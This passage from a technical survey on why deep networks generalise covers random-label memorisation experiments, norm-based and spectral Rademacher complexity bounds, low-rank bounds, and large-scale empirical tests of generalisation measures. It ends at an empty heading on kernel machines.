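A network trained on true labels and one trained on random labels can both reach zero training error yet be very different functions. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) looked for the differences during training.

In one experiment they trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 different starting points, and counted how often it misclassified each example. With real data, the network got some examples right nearly every time and others wrong nearly every time. When the inputs were noise, the counts varied between examples no more than they would by chance. Real images with random labels fell in between, so the network made some use of shared patterns even there.

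They then randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Accuracy on held-out images with true labels peaked before the networks had fitted most of their training set, and declined as they fitted the rest. The networks had learned the patterns in the real labels before memorising the random ones.

To measure how complicated the learned function was, Arpit and colleagues searched for a slightly altered version of each held-out image that the network assigned to a different class. The changes were at most 0.3 on a pixel scale from 0 to 255, too small for a person to notice. The fraction of images with such a version rose during training and was higher for networks trained on noise. Unlike the whole-class measures, this fraction separates true from random labels, but it is not a generalisation bound, and the experiment does not show how to derive one from it.

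Arpit and colleagues also disagreed in part with Zhang and colleagues about regularisation. They tried many strengths of each method on CIFAR-10 and found that dropout could greatly reduce training accuracy on random labels with little loss of held-out accuracy on true labels. This weakens the argument against bounds that depend on the algorithm, because training with suitable dropout may no longer produce the 90-point gap on random labels. However, they mainly describe dropout as slowing memorisation, so longer training might restore the gap.

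*Memorization in image classification* (2026) reports that networks trained independently to memorise the same random labels agree on the memorised examples but differ substantially on unseen inputs.

### How far the norms can fall

If a network can do equally well on a real task with much smaller weights, a much smaller function class would suffice. Graf, Zeng and colleagues (2022), in *On Measuring Excess Capacity in Neural Networks*, call the difference in size excess capacity. They measured it with an upper bound on Rademacher complexity that depends on each layer's Lipschitz constant and the distance of the layer's weights from their starting values.

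They trained an 18-layer residual network, in which shortcut connections carry signals past some of the layers, on three image collections of increasing difficulty. In some runs they limited both properties. Every 15 steps of gradient descent, they moved the weights to a nearby point that came closer to satisfying the limits. They then looked for the strictest limits that did not increase the test error. The table shows each quantity without limits and then with them. The first two columns are medians over the layers.

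| Images | Lipschitz constant | Distance from start | Training error | Test error | Complexity bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.63 → 0.80 | 60 → 50 | 0% → 6% | 24% → 21% | $1.0\cdot10^{10}$ → $1.8\cdot10^{8}$ |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.17 → 0.80 | 129 → 70 | 0% → 36% | 54% → 52% | $1.7\cdot10^{11}$ → $2.6\cdot10^{8}$ |
| Tiny ImageNet | 3.05 → 0.80 | 287 → 130 | 0% → 41% | 62% → 62% | $4.5\cdot10^{13}$ → $8.9\cdot10^{8}$ |

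The unrestricted networks thus had far larger norms than these tasks required, especially on the harder tasks. On Tiny ImageNet, the limits reduced the complexity bound by a factor of about 50,000. With the limits, the bounds for the three tasks are within a factor of five of one another.

The values are still useless as guarantees. The complexity can never exceed 1, but the smallest bound in the table is 180 million. Since the bound falls roughly as $1/\sqrt n$, CIFAR-10 would need about $10^{21}$ images to bring it down to 1. Graf and colleagues have a second bound that relies more on counting parameters. It gives much smaller values, between about 800 and 1,100, but the limits on the weights hardly change it.

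Graf and colleagues report no test of whether the restricted class still contains networks that fit random labels. The restricted residual networks did not fit even all the true labels, which makes a perfect fit to random ones unlikely under the same training procedure. Their 11-layer network without shortcuts would be a better candidate for such a test, because on CIFAR-10 it kept a training error of zero and a test error of 17% under limits that reduced its complexity bound from $1.2\cdot10^{12}$ to $6.6\cdot10^{8}$. If it could not fit random labels within those limits, the random-label argument would not apply to the restricted class.

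### Random labels alongside true ones

Training on random labels alone shows what a network can memorise, but not how much it memorises while learning a real task. Becker and Risse (2024), in *Learned Random Label Predictions as a Neural Network Complexity Metric*, measured this with an early version of the random-label output layers that Becker and colleagues later attached to networks trained on ImageNet. On CIFAR-100, with ten possible random labels, the accuracy of these layers kept rising after the network had fitted almost all the true labels, and reached nearly 100%.

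Becker and Risse then penalised the network for features from which the added layers could recover the random labels. The penalty reduced accuracy on random labels but did not improve test accuracy. They regard this result as contradicting the theory of Rademacher complexity, but it does not really do so, because the theory gives only an upper limit on the generalisation gap. Lowering the limit need not lower the gap, especially when the gap was already far below it.

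The later experiments gave mixed results. On ImageNet, Becker and colleagues found that a similar penalty raised the test accuracy of a vision transformer by 1.5 percentage points, to 68.5%. On CIFAR-100, even a weak penalty lowered the test accuracy of a convolutional network. The penalty also stopped helping when they trained on only a small part of ImageNet, although the network memorised more. They attribute this to some kinds of image being so rare in a small sample that a network can do no better than memorise individual examples. When they added wrong labels to ImageNet, which are of no use on new images, the penalty helped considerably.

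A network can still memorise random labels in earlier layers when its accuracy on them is low at the last layer. When Becker and colleagues applied the penalty only at the last layer, accuracy on random labels increased in layers 2 to 6. Applying it to all twelve layers suppressed memorisation throughout, as far as the added layers could detect, but then test accuracy did not improve.

### Capacity in bits

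Language models predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), so the natural analogue of random labels is text made of random tokens. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) used such text in *How much do language models memorize?* to measure how many bits a model can store.

Each sequence had 64 tokens, drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, so a token contains 11 bits of information and a sequence contains 704. A trained model assigns a probability $p$ to every sequence, and a standard compression method can encode the sequence in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. This is 704 bits if the model has learned nothing and close to zero if it has memorised the sequence. The total saving over the data set is the number of bits the model has memorised, because the tokens have no pattern from which it could generalise.

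Morris and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style models, with up to about 20 million parameters, on data sets of increasing size. The models memorised small data sets completely. As the data sets grew, the number of stored bits levelled off at about 3.6 per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, or about 36,000 sequences. Doubling the precision of the weights from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.5 to 3.8 bits per parameter, so most of the extra precision was not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds on what the models could store, since gradient descent may not find the best weights.

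The number of bits per parameter varies. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applies the same method to random labels with another family of transformers and finds about 0.8 bits per parameter. In both studies, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The random labels in the CIFAR-10 experiment contain 166,000 bits, or only about 0.1 bits per parameter for the networks that Zhang and colleagues trained. If those networks had a similar capacity per parameter, it is not surprising that they could memorise the labels.

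Morris and colleagues found that, on real text, test loss rose as the data set's size approached the model's capacity and fell rapidly once the data set exceeded that capacity. They suggest this may be because a model without room for individual examples has to store what the examples have in common.

Large language models are trained on far more tokens than they could memorise if the tokens were random. Morris and colleagues mention one with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 29 billion bits, less than 0.02% of the information in 15 trillion random tokens from its vocabulary. Trained on such tokens, it would have almost the same loss on the training data as on new data, so the argument's step requiring a near-maximal gap between the two on random data would fail.

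A bound that depends only on the function class could therefore be informative for such a model. If the 15 trillion tokens were independent examples, even the crude count of $2^{32p}$ functions would limit the gap to about 8 percentage points for a loss between 0 and 1. Tokens from the same document are not independent, so a valid bound cannot treat each token as an independent example.

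## Norm bounds for deep networks, and their values on trained networks

The random-label argument does not rule out bounds that depend on the trained weights. The two-layer bound derived earlier extends to any number of layers, but the extended bounds contain the product of the layers' norms. On real networks this product is usually so large that the guarantee is vacuous. Researchers have therefore also tested whether these bounds at least rise and fall with the test error.

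Let a network with $L$ layers compute

$$f(x)=W_L\,\sigma\big(W_{L-1}\,\sigma(\cdots\sigma(W_1x)\cdots)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ is the ReLU and every input has Euclidean norm at most $B$. The running example is a network with ten layers of Frobenius norm 3, inputs of norm 1 and 50,000 training examples, the number in CIFAR-10. The product of its norms is $3^{10}=59{,}049$. Complexity bounds fall as $1/\sqrt n$, and dividing the product by $\sqrt{50{,}000}\approx224$ leaves 264.

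### Peeling off one layer at a time

Suppose that the Frobenius norm of $W_j$ is at most $M_j$. The last layer of a network with one output is a vector, and the best choice for matching random signs $s_i$ points in the direction of the signed sum of its inputs. If $h$ is the function that the layers below compute, then

$$\sup_{\|W_L\|_F\le M_L}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_iW_L\,\sigma(h(x_i))=M_L\,\Big\|\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n s_i\,\sigma(h(x_i))\Big\|_2.$$

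This removes the last layer at the price of a factor $M_L$. For the next one, write $h(x)=Wg(x)$, where $g$ is the output of the layer below and the rows $w_j$ of $W$ are the weight vectors of the neurons. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so

$$\Big\|\sum_i s_i\,\sigma(Wg(x_i))\Big\|_2^2=\sum_j\|w_j\|_2^2\,\Big(\sum_i s_i\,\sigma\big(\big\langle \tfrac{w_j}{\|w_j\|_2},g(x_i)\big\rangle\big)\Big)^2.$$

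The squared lengths $\|w_j\|_2^2$ add up to at most $M_{L-1}^2$. The right-hand side is therefore largest when the neuron that best matches the noise has all of the weight and the others have none. The contraction inequality then removes the ReLU from that neuron, but the square hides the sign of its sum, and contraction with an absolute value costs a factor of 2. What remains is $2M_{L-1}$ times the norm of $\frac1n\sum_is_ig(x_i)$, which has the same form as before with one layer fewer. Repeating the step down to the inputs gives

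$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(F)\le 2^{L-1}\,\frac{B\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro (2015) proved this bound in *Norm-Based Capacity Control in Neural Networks*. The norms multiply because each layer acts on the output of the one below, so doubling the weights of any layer doubles the network's output. The width does not appear in the bound because the worst case needs only one neuron in each layer. For the running example, the complexity bound is $512\times264$, or about 135,000.

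Neyshabur and colleagues show that limiting the Euclidean norm of each neuron's weight vector, instead of the Frobenius norm of the whole layer, does not restrict the class of networks with three or more layers and unlimited width. The class can shatter any number of points with an arbitrarily small product of norms. Their construction replaces a hidden neuron with, for example, 10,000 identical copies and inserts a neuron above them that averages their outputs. The function stays the same, but the averaging neuron has 10,000 weights of $1/10{,}000$, whose Euclidean norm is only $0.01$, so each insertion divides the product of norms by 100. Limiting each neuron's $\ell_1$ norm avoids this problem because the averaging neuron's weights have $\ell_1$ norm 1.

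Weight decay penalises the sum of all squared weights. If that sum is at most $S$, the product of the Frobenius norms is at most $(S/L)^{L/2}$, which it reaches when the $L$ layers share the sum equally. With $S = 90$ and ten layers, this maximum is 59,049, as in the example. Neyshabur and colleagues prove that when only this sum is bounded, the number of training examples needed in the worst case grows exponentially with depth.

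### Reducing the cost of depth

The factor $2^{L-1}$ comes from the proof. Golowich and colleagues reduced it to about $\sqrt L$ by peeling inside an exponential. For any $\lambda>0$, the convexity of the exponential gives

$$\mathbb E\sup_{f}\sum_i s_if(x_i)\le\frac1\lambda\ln\,\mathbb E\sup_{f}\exp\Big(\lambda\sum_i s_if(x_i)\Big).$$

Each peeling step still doubles the expectation on the right, but now the doublings accumulate inside the logarithm, where $L$ of them add only $L\ln2$. Write $P=\prod_jM_j$. After all the layers have gone, the remaining random quantity is $P\,\|\sum_is_ix_i\|_2$. Its mean is at most $PB\sqrt n$, and its fluctuations add at most $\lambda P^2B^2n/2$. The total is

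$$\frac{L\ln2}{\lambda}+\frac{\lambda P^2B^2n}{2}+PB\sqrt n.$$

The best $\lambda$ balances the first two terms, and dividing by $n$ yields

$$\widehat{\mathrm{Rad}}_n(F)\le\big(\sqrt{2L\ln2}+1\big)\,\frac{B\prod_jM_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

For ten layers, the leading factor is 4.7 instead of 512, which lowers the bound for the running example from 135,000 to about 1,250.

This inequality also extends the earlier results on random labels to deep networks. A class that fits random signs exactly has Rademacher complexity at least 1, so with ten layers, 50,000 examples and inputs of norm 1, the product of the layers' norms must be at least $224/4.7\approx47$. Ten layers of Frobenius norm 1.47 reach that product, so a deep network can reach it without very large weights in any single layer.

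Golowich and colleagues remove the dependence on depth entirely if the product of the Frobenius norms is not much larger than the product of the spectral norms. A matrix's Frobenius and spectral norms are equal only when it has rank 1, so it maps every input to a multiple of one fixed vector. If the two products differ by only a constant factor in a very deep network, at least one of the early layers must be close to rank 1. Replacing that layer with a matrix of exactly rank 1 barely changes the function the network computes. The layer's output then depends on a single number, so the new network is a shallow network followed by a Lipschitz function of one variable, which adds little complexity.

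The depth-free bound shrinks more slowly with sample size, as $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/2}$. Even if we ignore its logarithmic factors, it is smaller than the $\sqrt L$ bound only when $L$ exceeds about $\sqrt n$, which is 224 layers for 50,000 examples. *On Size-Independent Sample Complexity of ReLU Networks* (2023) refines the $\sqrt L$ bound by replacing $\sqrt L$ with the square root of a sum that has one term per layer, each at most 1. If the terms shrink quickly from layer to layer, the sum stays bounded at any depth.

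### From a fixed limit to the trained weights

All of these bounds require a limit on the norms that is set before the data are seen. Ordinary training imposes no such limit, and we learn the norms only when it ends. Golowich and colleagues sketch how a union bound over norm levels solves this problem.

The margin bound from earlier contains the term $\frac2\gamma\mathrm{Rad}_n(F)$. Dividing the last layer by $\gamma$ turns a margin of $\gamma$ into a margin of 1 and divides the product $P$ of the layer norms by $\gamma$, so only the ratio $P/\gamma$ matters. We can limit the product without limiting each layer separately, because the layers of a ReLU network can be rescaled to have equal norms without changing the function. We therefore apply the bound to the classes of networks for which $P/\gamma$ is at most $2, 4, 8, \ldots$, with failure probability $\delta/(k(k+1))$ for the $k$-th class.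 These probabilities add up to $\delta$, so all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$. After training, we compute $P/\gamma$ and use the bound for the smallest class that contains the network.

Rounding up to the next power of two at most doubles the complexity term when $P/\gamma$ is above 1. For the running example with $\gamma=1$, the network belongs to the sixteenth class, whose limit is 65,536. Its failure probability is $\delta/272$ rather than $\delta$, which raises the last term of the bound from 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points when $\delta=0.05$.

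Leaving the norms out would make the bound invalid. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) illustrates this with a hypothetical bound that contains the margin, the width and the depth but no norms. Scaling up the last layer would increase the margin and bring this bound close to zero without changing any classification.

With a margin of 1, the complexity term for the running example is about 2,500. Reducing it to 1 would require about 310 billion examples, or layers with a Frobenius norm of at most 1.37. That norm limit is severe, because a layer that preserves length along $k$ perpendicular directions has Frobenius norm at least $\sqrt k$. A layer of norm 1.37 can therefore preserve length along only one such direction, and a layer of norm 3, as in the example, along at most nine.

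### Spectral norms and a reference network

A layer that preserves many directions has a large Frobenius norm but need not stretch anything. Its spectral norm can be 1. Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) therefore built their bound, in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, around the product of the spectral norms, which limits the Lipschitz constant of the whole network. Choose reference matrices $V_1,\dots,V_L$ before seeing the data, and let $b_j$ be the sum of the Euclidean lengths of the rows of $W_j-V_j$. The spectral complexity of the network is

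$$R=\Big(\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|\Big)\Big(\sum_{j=1}^L\Big(\frac{b_j}{\|W_j\|}\Big)^{2/3}\Big)^{3/2}.$$

The test error is at most the fraction of training examples with margin below $\gamma$, plus $BR/(\gamma\sqrt n)$ up to constants and logarithms of the width and the sample size, plus a small term for the failure probability. The bound holds simultaneously for all networks and all margins.

The proof estimates covering numbers instead of using peeling. A covering number is the number of functions needed so that every function in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of one of them on the sample. For a single layer, Maurey's lemma, which Bartlett had used in the 1990s, gives a small set of matrices that approximates all the permitted ones. An error made in one layer is then multiplied by at most the spectral norm of each layer above it. If layer $j$ may contribute $\varepsilon_j$ to the final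 error, the logarithm of the number of matrices it needs is proportional to $(a_j/\varepsilon_j)^2$, where $a_j$ is $b_j/\|W_j\|$ times the product of all the spectral norms. Dividing a total error $\varepsilon$ among the layers to minimise the sum of these logarithms gives a sum proportional to $(\sum_ja_j^{2/3})^3/\varepsilon^2$, which explains the unusual exponents in $R$. A standard integral converts the covering numbers into a bound on Rademacher complexity.

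The table compares the complexity bounds for two networks that fit the running example, with all reference matrices zero. In the first, every layer has a single active neuron with a weight vector of length 3. In the second, every layer has nine active neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. All Frobenius norms are 3, but the spectral norms are 3 in the first network and 1 in the second. The table omits the constants and logarithms of the spectral bound and ignores the small changes needed for networks with several outputs.

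| Bound | One neuron per layer | Nine neurons per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Neyshabur and colleagues | 135,000 | 135,000 |
| Golowich and colleagues | 1,250 | 1,250 |
| Bartlett and colleagues | 8,350 | 1.3 |

Neither of the two later bounds is always better. The spectral bound is much smaller when a layer spreads its weight over many directions, but it depends more strongly on depth. When the reference is zero, $b_j/\|W_j\|$ is at least 1, so the second factor of $R$ is at least $L^{3/2}$. As Golowich and colleagues point out, the bound is then trivial once $L$ reaches about $n^{1/3}$, or 37 layers for 50,000 examples, even if the product of the spectral norms is 1. In the form of the bound that they quote, the omitted logarithms multiply the 1.3 by about 67 for a network of width 512.

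Reference matrices help when training moves the weights only a short distance. For residual networks, Bartlett and colleagues suggest the identity matrix, because a layer that changes nothing should not count as complex. The random starting weights are another natural choice. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) note in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* that the distance of the weights from zero grows as the square root of the width, but their distance from the starting point does not grow with width.

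However, the reference does not affect the product of spectral norms. ReLU networks of width $m$ are commonly initialised with independent Gaussian weights of variance $2/m$. A large square matrix of such weights has spectral norm close to $2\sqrt2$, so the product for ten of them is about $2^{15}=32{,}768$ before training.

### What no proof can improve

Some of these factors come from the function class itself. A ReLU network with one active neuron in each layer computes $\pm P\,\sigma(\langle u,x\rangle)$, where $u$ has length 1 and $P$ is the product of the norms. Since $\sigma(z)-\sigma(-z)=z$, the complexity of these functions is at least half that of the linear functions with norm at most $P$. If the inputs in the running example are perpendicular, the true complexity of the class is therefore between 132 and 1,250. A sharper proof could improve the bound by a factor of about ten at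 most, and the bound would still be vacuous at a margin of 1.

Bartlett and colleagues prove a lower bound of this kind for spectral norms. For inputs of fixed length, the complexity is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ times the product. This lower bound has no counterpart to the second factor of $R$, so that factor may be larger than necessary. Golowich and colleagues add that limiting the spectral norms alone cannot give a bound independent of the width $m$, because for some inputs and loss functions the complexity is larger by a factor of $\sqrt m$. Their lower bound for Frobenius norms does not have this factor.

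*Initialization-Dependent Sample Complexity of Linear Predictors and Neural Networks* (2023) shows that limiting the Frobenius norm of the first layer and the spectral norms of the others gives a bound that does not depend on the network's size. The result builds on a simpler class with a norm limit $B$, which needs about $2^{B^2/\epsilon^2}$ examples to reach accuracy $\epsilon$, with a matching lower bound. For $B=3$ and $\epsilon=0.1$ this is $2^{900}$, ignoring constants and logarithms in the exponent, so a bound that does not depend on size can still be too large to be useful.

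None of these lower bounds rules out a better bound for a narrower class.

### Bounds for layers of low rank

One way to narrow the class is to use the rank of the weight matrices. Training with weight decay tends to produce matrices that are approximately of low rank, and Ledent, Alves and Lei (2025), in *Generalization Bounds for Rank-sparse Neural Networks*, cite an exact result for linear networks, which have no activation functions. Suppose $L$ matrices have product $A$, and let $\sigma_i(A)$ be the singular values of $A$, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. If the layers are wide enough, the smallest possible sum of the squared Frobenius norms is

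$$L\sum_i\sigma_i(A)^{2/L}.$$

With ten layers, a singular value of 100 contributes only 2.5 times as much as a singular value of 1. As the depth grows, every nonzero singular value contributes nearly the same amount, so weight decay penalises the rank of $A$ more than the size of its entries.

Peeling cannot make use of low rank. It measures a layer by the largest value of $\|Wv\|_2$ for a noise vector $v$, and among matrices of a given spectral norm, one of rank 1 already attains the maximum. Pinto, Rangamani and Poggio (2024), in *On Generalization Bounds for Neural Networks with Low Rank Layers*, instead give every output coordinate of a layer its own Gaussian noise, so that a matrix of higher rank can match more of it. They then apply a chain rule that Maurer had proved for Gaussian complexity. Let $Y$ be a set of vectors, such as the possible outputs of the lower layers on the sample,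 and let $F$ be the class of functions that the next layer can apply to them. For any $y_0$ in $Y$,

$$G(F(Y))\le C_1\,\mathrm{Lip}(F)\,G(Y)+C_2\,\mathrm{diam}(Y)\,Q(F,Y)+G(F(y_0)).$$

Here $G$ is Gaussian complexity without the division by $n$, $\mathrm{Lip}(F)$ is the largest Lipschitz constant in $F$, and $\mathrm{diam}(Y)$ is the largest distance between two points of $Y$. The quantity $Q$ measures how well differences between the outputs of $F$ can match noise, relative to the distance between the inputs, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are fixed constants. The complexity of the lower layers passes upwards multiplied only by a spectral norm and $C_1$, while the new layer's own contribution enters as a sum. The ranks of different layers therefore don't multiply. For $L$ layers of rank at most $r$ and width $m$, the resulting bound is of order

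$$C_1^L\,L\,r\,\sqrt{\frac mn}\,\prod_{j=1}^L\|W_j\|.$$

Pinto and colleagues present this bound as an improvement on Golowich and colleagues' bound for low-rank networks, but the improvement depends on ignoring the factor $C_1^L$. This factor is exponential in depth and comes from the chain rule, which avoids a different exponential dependence on depth. Ledent and colleagues estimate that $C_1$ is at least 11, which makes the factor at least 25.9 billion for ten layers.

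Ledent and colleagues avoid this constant by returning to covering numbers. They measure each layer by $\sum_i\sigma_i^p$, where $\sigma_i$ are its singular values. This sum approaches the rank as $p$ approaches zero and equals the squared Frobenius norm at $p=2$. Their bound holds for all $p$ at once, and $p$ can differ between layers. In earlier spectral bounds, the number of examples needed grows as the square of the product of spectral norms. In theirs, the exponent is $2p/(p+2)$, which is $2/3$ at $p=1$ and approaches zero as $p$ does. In that limit, a network with $L$ layers of width $m$ and rank $r$ needs on the order of $mrL^2$ examples, up to logarithms. Ten layers of width 512 and rank 9 would need about 460,000 examples, compared with about 26 million under a bound based on the full parameter count. The smaller figure is still nine times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, before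 including constants and logarithms.

Convolutional networks are another narrower class, because each neuron depends on only a small patch of its layer's input. Galanti and colleagues derived norm bounds for such networks, which Pinto and colleagues describe as nearly non-vacuous. Ledent and colleagues caution that these bounds grow exponentially with depth unless the patches are very small.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

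Vacuous bounds could still be informative if they were proportional to the generalisation gap. Bartlett and colleagues tested this by training AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with true and with random labels, using stochastic gradient descent without weight decay or other explicit regularisation. The product of the spectral norms was larger for random labels and rose with the gap during training. The Euclidean norm of all the weights did not follow the gap in this way.

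However, the product kept growing after the gap had levelled off. Dividing it by the margin removed this growth, since the margins were growing too. The margins alone had similar distributions for true and random labels, but after division by the spectral complexity they were clearly smaller for random labels. So this measure passes the test that Zhang and colleagues set.

The comparison between data sets was less clear. The normalised margins for MNIST were far larger than those for CIFAR-10, as expected for an easier task. But the margins for CIFAR-100 with true labels were about the same as those for CIFAR-10 with random labels, even though a network can learn a good deal from true labels and nothing from random ones. Weight decay had no visible effect on the margins. Bartlett and colleagues report the results only as curves on adjusted scales, which show whether the measure rises and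 falls with the gap but not how large the bound is.

### More data, larger bounds

A bound that explains why a network generalises should shrink as the training set grows, at about the same rate as the test error. Nagarajan and Kolter checked this on MNIST with fully connected networks of depth 5 and width 1,024. They trained with stochastic gradient descent, using one example per step, and stopped each run when the network classified 99% of its training data correctly with a margin of at least 10. This kept the training error and the margin comparable across sample sizes.

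The test error fell roughly as $n^{-0.43}$, but the distance of the weights from their starting values grew at least as fast as $n^{0.4}$, and the product of the spectral norms grew in proportion to $n$. These increases more than cancelled the $1/\sqrt n$ in the bounds, so the bound of Bartlett and colleagues and a similar one by Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and others grew at least as fast as $n^{0.68}$. With sixteen times as much data, the test error would fall by a factor of 3.3 while the bounds would rise by a factor of at least 6.6. A crude bound based on the number of parameters, by contrast, falls as $1/\sqrt n$.

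Nagarajan and Kolter tried several ways to improve the bounds. They measured distance from the weights of another training run instead of from the starting weights, but the distance between two runs on different samples also grew with the sample size, as did the distance between two runs on the same sample in a different order. Replacing the margin of 10 with the median margin only slowed the growth to about $n^{0.48}$, even though half of the training set then falls below the margin. The norms also grew when they trained with the squared loss, so the growth is not limited to loss functions that keep decreasing as the outputs get larger.

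They also considered whether the networks had learned simple decision boundaries but added a narrow spike in the output around each training example. Such spikes would raise the margins on the training set and inflate any margin bound without affecting test error. The average margin should then stay much higher on the training set than on new data, but the difference shrank as $n^{-0.33}$, so spikes cannot be the main explanation.

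The batch size and the depth made a large difference:

| Network | Norm bounds | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| Depth 5, one example per step | $n^{0.68}$ | $n^{-0.43}$ |
| Depth 5, 32 examples per step | $n^{-0.23}$ | $n^{-0.44}$ |
| One hidden layer of 50,000 neurons | $n^{-0.07}$ | $n^{-0.35}$ |

With 32 examples per step, the bounds fall as the sample grows, so rising bounds are not a general property of trained networks. They fall only about half as fast as the test error on this logarithmic scale. Nagarajan and Kolter suggest that smaller batches make the updates noisier and move the weights further from their initial values without making the learned function worse. Consistent with this, when they held the sample at 16,384 examples and increased the batch size, the bounds fell by about two orders of magnitude while the test error rose slightly. They also constructed learning problems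 in which every two-sided uniform convergence bound is nearly vacuous, but the measurements here do not depend on that result.

### Comparisons over thousands of networks

In *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on photographs of house numbers. They varied the batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, width, weight decay and optimisation method, aiming for the same training loss in every run. They then computed about 40 measures for each network and tested whether each measure ranked the networks in the order of their generalisation gaps.

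Jiang and colleagues scored the rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is the fraction of pairs of networks that a measure puts in the right order minus the fraction it puts in the wrong order. A high score can be misleading. Depth affects the generalisation gap, so a measure based only on depth, with networks of equal depth ordered at random, would reach $\tau=0.36$. They therefore also calculated $\tau$ for groups of networks that differ in only one setting, and averaged over the groups and then over the seven settings. The depth-only measure scores 0.11 on this version.

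Many norm measures did worse than chance. The bound based on the product of spectral norms correlated strongly and negatively with the generalisation gap. Jiang and colleagues found this particularly when the training procedure added randomness, which fits Nagarajan and Kolter's observation that smaller batches raise the bounds and lower the test error. The most successful measures were based on sharpness, or how much perturbing the weights raises the training loss. These include measures from PAC-Bayes bounds, which apply to networks with randomly perturbed weights.

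This is consistent with the AlexNet results, because Bartlett and colleagues compared tasks of very different difficulty, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared networks trained on the same task and deliberately excluded random labels as an artificial source of variation. A measure can separate networks trained on random labels from those trained on real labels and still rank two good networks in the wrong order.

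*In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020), by Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues, objects to the averaging. They argue that a theory is wrong if its predictions are correct for width but not for depth, and that an average hides this. They trained networks on the same two image collections with different widths, depths, learning rates and training set sizes, and tested 24 measures on more than 1.6 million pairs of networks. Each measure had to predict which network in a pair had the larger gap, and its score was its error rate in the group of experiments where it did worst.

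By this standard, no measure did better than random guessing, and every measure got all its predictions wrong for some change of settings. Because the worst case is a harsh criterion, the results for single settings are more informative. Most measures reliably predicted the effect of a larger training set. None reliably predicted the effects of width and depth, although some PAC-Bayes measures predicted them in a large fraction of the experiments. Norm measures were the best at predicting the effect of the learning rate.

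The success with training set size is surprising given Nagarajan and Kolter's measurements, which Dziugaite and colleagues mention. Batch size may explain the difference, since the bounds moved in the right direction even in Nagarajan and Kolter's experiments with batches of 32. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) argues that this fragility is widespread.

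### Rescaling a network without changing it

Another objection to norms, which needs no experiments, is that rescaling the weights can change the norms without changing the network's function. For example, if we multiply all the weights of one ReLU layer by 10 and divide those of the next layer by 10, we change the sum of the squared weights and the weights' distance from their initial values. We can make either quantity as large as we like by choosing a large enough factor.

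Rescaling whole layers by factors that cancel doesn't change the product of the layers' norms, but rescaling a single neuron can. For example, if two neurons have weight vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ and output weights 1 and 1, both layers have Frobenius norm $\sqrt2$, so the product is 2. Multiplying the first weight vector by 10 and dividing its output weight by 10 leaves the function the same, but the norms become $\sqrt{101}$ and $\sqrt{1.01}$, and their product is 10.1.

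The generalisation bounds are still valid, and because they hold for all weights at once, we can evaluate them at the rescaling that gives the smallest value. For a two-layer network, the smallest product of Frobenius norms over these rescalings is $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_2$, which is again 2 in the example and doesn't change when we rescale a neuron. Neyshabur and colleagues prove a related result for any depth. If we measure each layer by the largest norm among its neurons' weight vectors, the smallest product over all networks of the same depth and width that compute a given function equals a version of the path norm introduced earlier.

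The objection is stronger when norms are used to explain generalisation. Dziugaite and colleagues give the example of a linear classifier with the smallest norm among those that classify the training data with margin 1. Its test error has a bound that is proportional to this norm and may even be close to the true error. Yet multiplying the weights by 100 after training would change the norm and leave the test error the same, so the norm cannot be the cause of the low error. The norm reflects how widely the two classes in the data can be separated.

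However, rescaling whole layers does not explain the measurements on MNIST. Rescaling leaves the product of the spectral norms unchanged, but this product grew with the sample size, and faster than the distance from the starting weights did.

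## Whether uniform convergence can explain networks that fit noise

When labels are noisy, the norm needed to interpolate them grows with the sample size, even for linear functions. Suppose the labels are $y_i=f^*(x_i)+\tau g_i$, a signal plus Gaussian noise. A class that can interpolate them must have Gaussian complexity at least $\tau$, as for pure noise, because the product of the signal and $g_i$ has mean zero. Linear functions with norm at most $B$, on inputs of norm 1, have complexity at most $B/\sqrt n$, so interpolation requires $B\ge\tau\sqrt n$. With $\tau=0.5$, the complexity must be at least 0.5 at every sample size, and the norm must be at least 50 for 10,000 examples and 500 for a million.

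Under the squared loss, every function has a test error of at least $\tau^2$, because nobody can predict the noise in a new label. This minimum is called the Bayes error. An interpolating function has zero training error, so its generalisation gap equals its test error, and a bound on that gap can at best approach $\tau^2$, not zero, as the sample grows. A learning method is consistent if its test error approaches the Bayes error. Overfitting is called benign when a method interpolates noisy labels and still predicts nearly as well as possible.

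Constants therefore matter far more than usual. If signal and noise have equal variance, always predicting zero has a test error of $2\tau^2$, so a bound that is too large by a factor of two is useless. The standard argument gives a much looser bound. Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro (2020) explain in *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* that contraction multiplies the complexity by a factor proportional to the largest labels and predictions, which grow with the sample size. For 10,000 examples, the largest noise value is about $4\tau$, and the resulting bound is at least about $32\tau^2$.

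### Kernel machines that fit noisy labels

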